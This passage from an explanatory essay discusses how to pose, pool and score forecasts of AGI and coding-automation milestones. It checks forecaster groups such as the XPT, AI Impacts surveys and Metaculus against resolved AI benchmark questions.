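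### Milestones and dashboards

The AI Futures Project's forecasters give separate medians for the Automated Coder and for top-expert-dominating AI, which the project treats as AGI. In April 2025, Lifland set his AGI median by adding a year to his superhuman coder median of 2030.

Asking about separate milestones helps show what forecasters disagree about. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032, a gap of a little over two years. Their AGI medians were four years apart, so nearly half of their difference over AGI concerned what happens after AI has automated coding. A single question about AGI would have hidden this. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported being close to Lifland on both milestones, but expected the Automated Coder sooner and AGI later than Lifland did. Their answer to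 a question about AGI alone would have shown only the longer timeline.

The milestones also show where a forecaster disagrees with a model. Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than that of the project's model, and his median for AGI was about a year and a half earlier, so the gap between them was about three years shorter than in the model. He thought progress after the first milestone would be faster than in the model, which leaves out the automation of hardware research and the wider economy.

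This system has weaknesses. Most of its published forecasts come from a few colleagues who share a model, so their errors are probably similar. A company will probably never face the choice that defines an Automated Coder, so someone will have to judge what it would have chosen. The original model also relied on METR's time horizons to estimate when that milestone would arrive. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, added evidence about revenue and how much AI speeds up developers. The dates became only slightly earlier, though the forecasters felt somewhat more confident in them.

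Dashboards usually merge different questions into one number. Goodheart Labs, for example, publishes an aggregate of AGI forecasts from several sources. On May 23, 2026, its median was 2031 and its 80% interval ran from 2027 to 2043, according to *Timeline* (2026), a web page that collects AGI forecasts. Four weeks later, Metaculus's medians were June 2028 for weakly general AI and February 2033 for its harder question. The dashboard's median lies between the two and is not a forecast of either event. It is convenient for following the general trend, as long as the mix of questions stays the same.

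That mix will change over time, because the easier questions resolve first. Suppose a dashboard gives equal weight to A's curve for an easier event and B's curve for a harder one. In 2030, neither event has happened, both curves take that into account, and the dashboard's median is 2049. Then the easier event happens, and the dashboard drops that question. Only B's curve is left, with a median of 2055, so the dashboard's date for AGI moves six years later even though AI has progressed. B would probably respond to the news with an earlier forecast, but that might not cancel the jump.

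Epoch AI asks readers to treat the pooled forecasts in its literature review with extra caution because the sources forecast slightly different things. Its staff also had to interpolate where a source gave no figure for a date they wanted. An organiser can avoid merging forecasts by showing the questions side by side with their criteria, as Alvin Ånestrand did in the analysis of forecasting questions that Longterm Wiki summarises. Another option is to publish an index and label it as one. Metaculus has proposed indexes that average many yes-or-no questions, weighted by how informative each one is. People forecast what the average will be when all the questions have resolved, and nobody has to treat it as the date of one event.

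### What the extra questions cost

Asking for three percentiles for each of five events requires fifteen numbers from each person, and many people will not finish. If the organiser instead splits 1,500 respondents evenly among the five events, each event gets 300 respondents. If their errors are independent, the typical error of each average would be more than twice as large as if all 1,500 had answered for every event.

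Forecasters' errors about AGI are unlikely to be independent, so splitting respondents between questions loses less accuracy than it seems to. With a correlation of 0.2 between any two people's errors, 1,500 forecasters are worth about 5.0 independent ones and 300 are worth about 4.9, so a large survey can split its respondents with almost no loss of accuracy. A small group loses more. Fourteen forecasters are worth 3.9 independent ones at that correlation, but if only three of them answer a question, they are worth 2.1, and one person joining or leaving can move the median by years. A group the size of the LessWrong thread would do better to ask everyone about two or three events.

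More definitions also mean more criteria that can go out of date. Tests become trivial or irrelevant, and forecasters find milestones that suit their purpose better, as the AI Futures Project did with the Automated Coder. An organiser who replaces a milestone can ask for forecasts of both the old and the new one in the same round. The difference between them then shows how much of any later shift comes from the new definition.

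## Checking the aggregates against events

An organiser who pools forecasts of different events separately can score each aggregate once its event happens. For AGI, that may take decades, and people may not agree that it has happened. Until then, the organiser can make two weaker checks, using the years that pass without AGI and other AI questions that have already resolved.

### Scoring a date distribution

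Yes-or-no forecasts are the easiest to score. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance and says so, their expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If they say 100% instead, it is 0.30. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper when, as here, honest answers get the best expected score.

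Two proper rules suit whole distributions. The logarithmic score uses the density f on the date T when the event happens, and higher is better:

score = ln f(T)

The continuous ranked probability score, which appeared earlier as a way to measure disagreement, compares the whole cumulative curve with a step at T, and lower is better. If AGI arrived at the start of 2035, the three invented forecasters and their equally weighted pool would get these scores:

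| Forecast | Probability per year at the start of 2035 | Logarithmic score | Continuous ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5% | −3.69 | 5.2 years |
| B | 2.0% | −3.91 | 11.3 years |
| C | 0.4% | −5.52 | 40.9 years |
| Linear pool | 1.6% | −4.11 | 15.0 years |

A barely beats B on the logarithmic score, which counts only the density on the date itself. A does more than twice as well on the continuous ranked probability score, because B put more probability on dates long after 2035. The logarithmic score also gives minus infinity to any forecast that put zero density on the actual date. Tim Dettmers expected AGI between 2035 and 2037 or never, so a literal version of his curve would get that score if AGI came in 2034. The continuous ranked probability score would penalize this near miss much less.

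As in the earlier example for 2050, the pool scores worse than A and B but better than its members' average, this time on both rules. We can't tell from one event whether A was skilful or lucky, though it provides some evidence. A's density in 2035 is 6.25 times C's, so anyone who had thought the two curves equally likely to be right should now favour A's by 6.25 to 1.

### Years without AGI

Until AGI arrives, the only observation is that it has not arrived by some date s. A forecaster gave this a probability of 1 − F(s). In the LessWrong thread, Daniel Kokotajlo's curve had a 39% chance of AGI before 2030 and Sammy Martin's had 5%, so the possible results in 2030 are lopsided:

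| Result | Kokotajlo's probability | Martin's probability | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI before 2030 | 39% | 5% | Kokotajlo, by 7.8 to 1 |
| No AGI before 2030 | 61% | 95% | Martin, by 1.6 to 1 |

Someone who initially gave the two curves even odds would be 89% confident in Kokotajlo's if AGI came, but only 61% confident in Martin's if it didn't. An early forecast loses a little credibility each year without the event and would regain far more if it happened.

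By late October 2026, about 5.8 of the nine years from the start of 2021 to 2030 had passed. If each curve spread its probability evenly over those nine years, Kokotajlo had put 25% on the part that had passed and Martin 3%. The absence of AGI then favours Martin by 1.3 to 1, which moves even odds to 56% for Martin and 44% for Kokotajlo. A later comment under Kokotajlo's forecast, apparently by Kokotajlo, describes it as "33% by 2026", which would make the ratio 1.4 to 1, still weak evidence.

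The pooled forecast has hardly been tested. It gave about a 30% chance of AGI by 2036, or roughly 2% a year, which implies a nearly 90% chance that AGI would not arrive by late 2026.

Other news can move a forecast much further than the passing of time. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), one forecaster's probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 fell from about 25% at the start of 2025 to about 15% after GPT-5's release that August. If the 25% had been spread evenly over the four years, eight months without full automation would have lowered it only to about 22%. The rest of the drop came from evidence about what that year's models could do.

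### The thread under a strict and a loose definition

These calculations assume that AGI has not arrived. Kokotajlo explained his forecast in terms of transformative AI, which on a strict reading has not arrived. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project still put his median for the Automated Coder, a milestone short of AGI, in mid-2028.

On a loose reading, AGI is already here. The four scholars at UC San Diego who call current language models AGI would say so. Martin had asked for an agent that can plan towards a goal and carry out the plan. By May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% chance of completing software tasks that take human experts about three hours. That arguably meets the planning condition, though not the breadth that Martin also wanted. (Even in 2020, the participant who gave some of the latest dates put 1% on AGI having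 already happened.)

Two readers who started at even odds can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same news. The strict reader is now about 44% confident in Kokotajlo's curve, and the loose reader 89%.

In the bet proposed between the two men, Martin would stake $78 against Kokotajlo's $22, and each expected to gain $17 by his own probabilities. The result of the bet also depends on the definition of AGI. Martin would already owe the $78 under a loose definition, but neither man would owe anything until 2030 under a strict one.

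Under the strict definition, if Kokotajlo had learned nothing since 2020 except that AGI had not arrived, his curve would now give it a chance of about (39 − 25)/75, or 19%, of arriving before 2030. The bet breaks even at 22%, so he should no longer want it. But he has learned a great deal since 2020, and his forecast from early 2026 gave AGI a 28% chance by January 2029, which is already above the break-even point a year before the bet's deadline.

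For another bet, Kokotajlo had partly addressed his worry that he would have little use for money after AGI. A third person would lend him his possible winnings in advance. Kokotajlo would repay the loan with interest in 2030 if he lost, and his opponent would repay it if he won.

### AI questions that have resolved

The largest set of graded forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people who forecast between June and October 2022. They worked in teams and could earn rewards both for their own accuracy and for arguments that made others more accurate. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

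Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had put on what actually happened in AI:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
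| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four ratios multiply to about 65 to 1 in favour of the domain experts. This would be very strong evidence if the questions were independent, but rapid progress in language models drove all four results, so they amount to little more than one test.

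The experts may also have expected more change in general. In climate technology, both groups were too optimistic, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Surveys of AI researchers have a mixed record. Asterisk graded the AI Impacts surveys of 2016 and 2022, which asked about the same 32 milestones. Of the milestones it could grade for the 2016 survey, respondents predicted six too early and six too late. The 2022 respondents predicted nine too late and none too early, and gave eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of happening as soon as they did. Some of the nine had already happened before the survey. ChatGPT, released three months after it, met five milestones that respondents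 had expected to take four to ten years.

The count of nine milestones early and none late is partly an artefact of the grading date. Asterisk graded the survey in 2023, and none of the median dates from 2022 was earlier than 2024, so no milestone could yet have been late. The eight large surprises are better evidence. Well-calibrated researchers should see about three such surprises among 32 milestones. As in the tournament, though, several of the surprises came from the same advances.

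Metaculus's record on AI is good but weaker than its record on other topics. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) describes a tournament in 2018 and 2019 in which Metaculus members made 2,700 predictions on 100 questions about AI. The average Brier score on the questions that had resolved was 0.146, about what a calibrated forecaster would get by being 82% sure of every answer. Asterisk also reports a comparison of Metaculus with Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula that estimates an event's probability from how often it has happened before. Metaculus beat the formula by 1.25 points over 1,373 questions of all kinds but by only 0.88 over the 56 about AI, perhaps because the AI questions were harder.

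*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, a late-2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives more recent forecasts from the expert panel LEAP. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. However, the set had only 15 problems, according to a note under the institute's post. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and the 2026 forecast amounted to about two.

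In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel for the longest time horizon, at 80% reliability, that METR would report by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, Mythos reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. If the 80% horizon doubled every seven months, the long-run pace for METR's 50% horizon, it would pass six hours by the end of 2026 and reach eight hours in early 2027. The median expert expected it to reach eight hours in 2030.

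Not every crowd has been too cautious. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers AI Digest's survey of 421 people, most of them recruited through its newsletter and social media posts. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

| Question about 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
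| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These medians were close on most of the benchmarks but far too low on revenue. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting value, but tripling the correct value would still have given only about $19 billion. The crowd's short timelines may have helped it on the benchmarks. But within the crowd, people who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 scored slightly better than the rest, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

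### What pooling fixes, and what it leaves

Taking the median forecast clearly improved accuracy in the XPT, by about one standard deviation over individual participants across all the resolved questions. But the individuals failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. There were only weak signs that the median beat the first, and it did not beat the second.

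Pooling forecasts doesn't cancel the errors that forecasters share. If each person's typical error is 15 years and the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.5, the average of 14 forecasts is typically off by about 11.0 years, and the average of 1,580 is still off by about 10.6. Changing the weights doesn't help much either when everyone is wrong in the same direction. The higher of the tournament's two group forecasts for the Olympiad result was 8.6%, so no weighted average of the two could have exceeded that.

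RAND's 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, suggests that one source of such errors is the social networks and incentives that forecasters and AI laboratories share. It also warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, which researchers directed, checked and revised.

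According to the review, forecasters have tended to place AGI about 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they made the forecast. Pooling would not remove a bias like that, however large the crowd. The evidence for this pattern is an analysis of 95 predictions, most of them informal and vague about what was being predicted, and the review calls the dataset limited.

The AI Impacts surveys don't fit the pattern of forecasts staying the same number of years away. Their 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 45 years away in 2016, 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. The forecasts for individual milestones fit the pattern better. Between 2016 and 2022, their expected dates moved later by a median of three years, half the six-year shift that would have kept them the same distance away.

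However, a constant distance isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who thinks AGI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, if it hasn't already, should always give a median twenty years away. The pattern is a bias only if forecasters repeat the number out of habit, or because it sounds neither reckless nor dismissive.

### From benchmarks to AGI

Nobody has a record of predicting AGI correctly. The RAND review adds that AI researchers know the field but are not trained forecasters, while superforecasters have the opposite problem, and there is no evidence on how to weight the two.

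The superforecasters' answers give some reason to doubt that skill on short, precise questions carries over to AGI. According to Hadshar, their median forecast in the XPT was about a 21% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In a survey after the tournament, they gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070. The later question defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that transforms the world as profoundly. More people answered it, and they were not rewarded for accuracy. Even so, people with excellent records on other topics had not settled on stable probabilities for AGI.

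*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on AI Impacts' first survey, answers this scepticism by arguing that although single breakthroughs may be unpredictable, long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been remarkably regular, and experts can use similar trends in AI. It also notes that pooled forecasts are usually more accurate than a randomly chosen individual's. The XPT results support both points, but its trend rule, which used no expert input, did at least as well as the pooled forecasts.

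Forecasters still have to judge what trends in benchmark scores imply about AGI. RE-Bench tasks, for example, give quick, clear feedback, while real AI research involves many parallel tasks and millions of lines of code. Two people can agree on next year's scores and disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because one thinks the scores are weaker evidence of progress toward it. Epoch AI gives Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil as an example.

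Real-world measures have also exceeded forecasts, revenue by more than any of the benchmarks. This weakens the claim that AI only looks impressive on tests. But revenue can grow quickly while important abilities are still missing, and people who expect AGI to need a separate invention will learn little from either measure. People who expect AGI to develop from present systems have better reason to move their dates earlier after so many underestimates.

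More of the XPT's questions resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom has affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%, although only five domain experts answered, according to Hadshar's figures. The result will favour the experts' figure by nine to one if he affirms it, and the superforecasters' by less than 1.1 to one if he doesn't.
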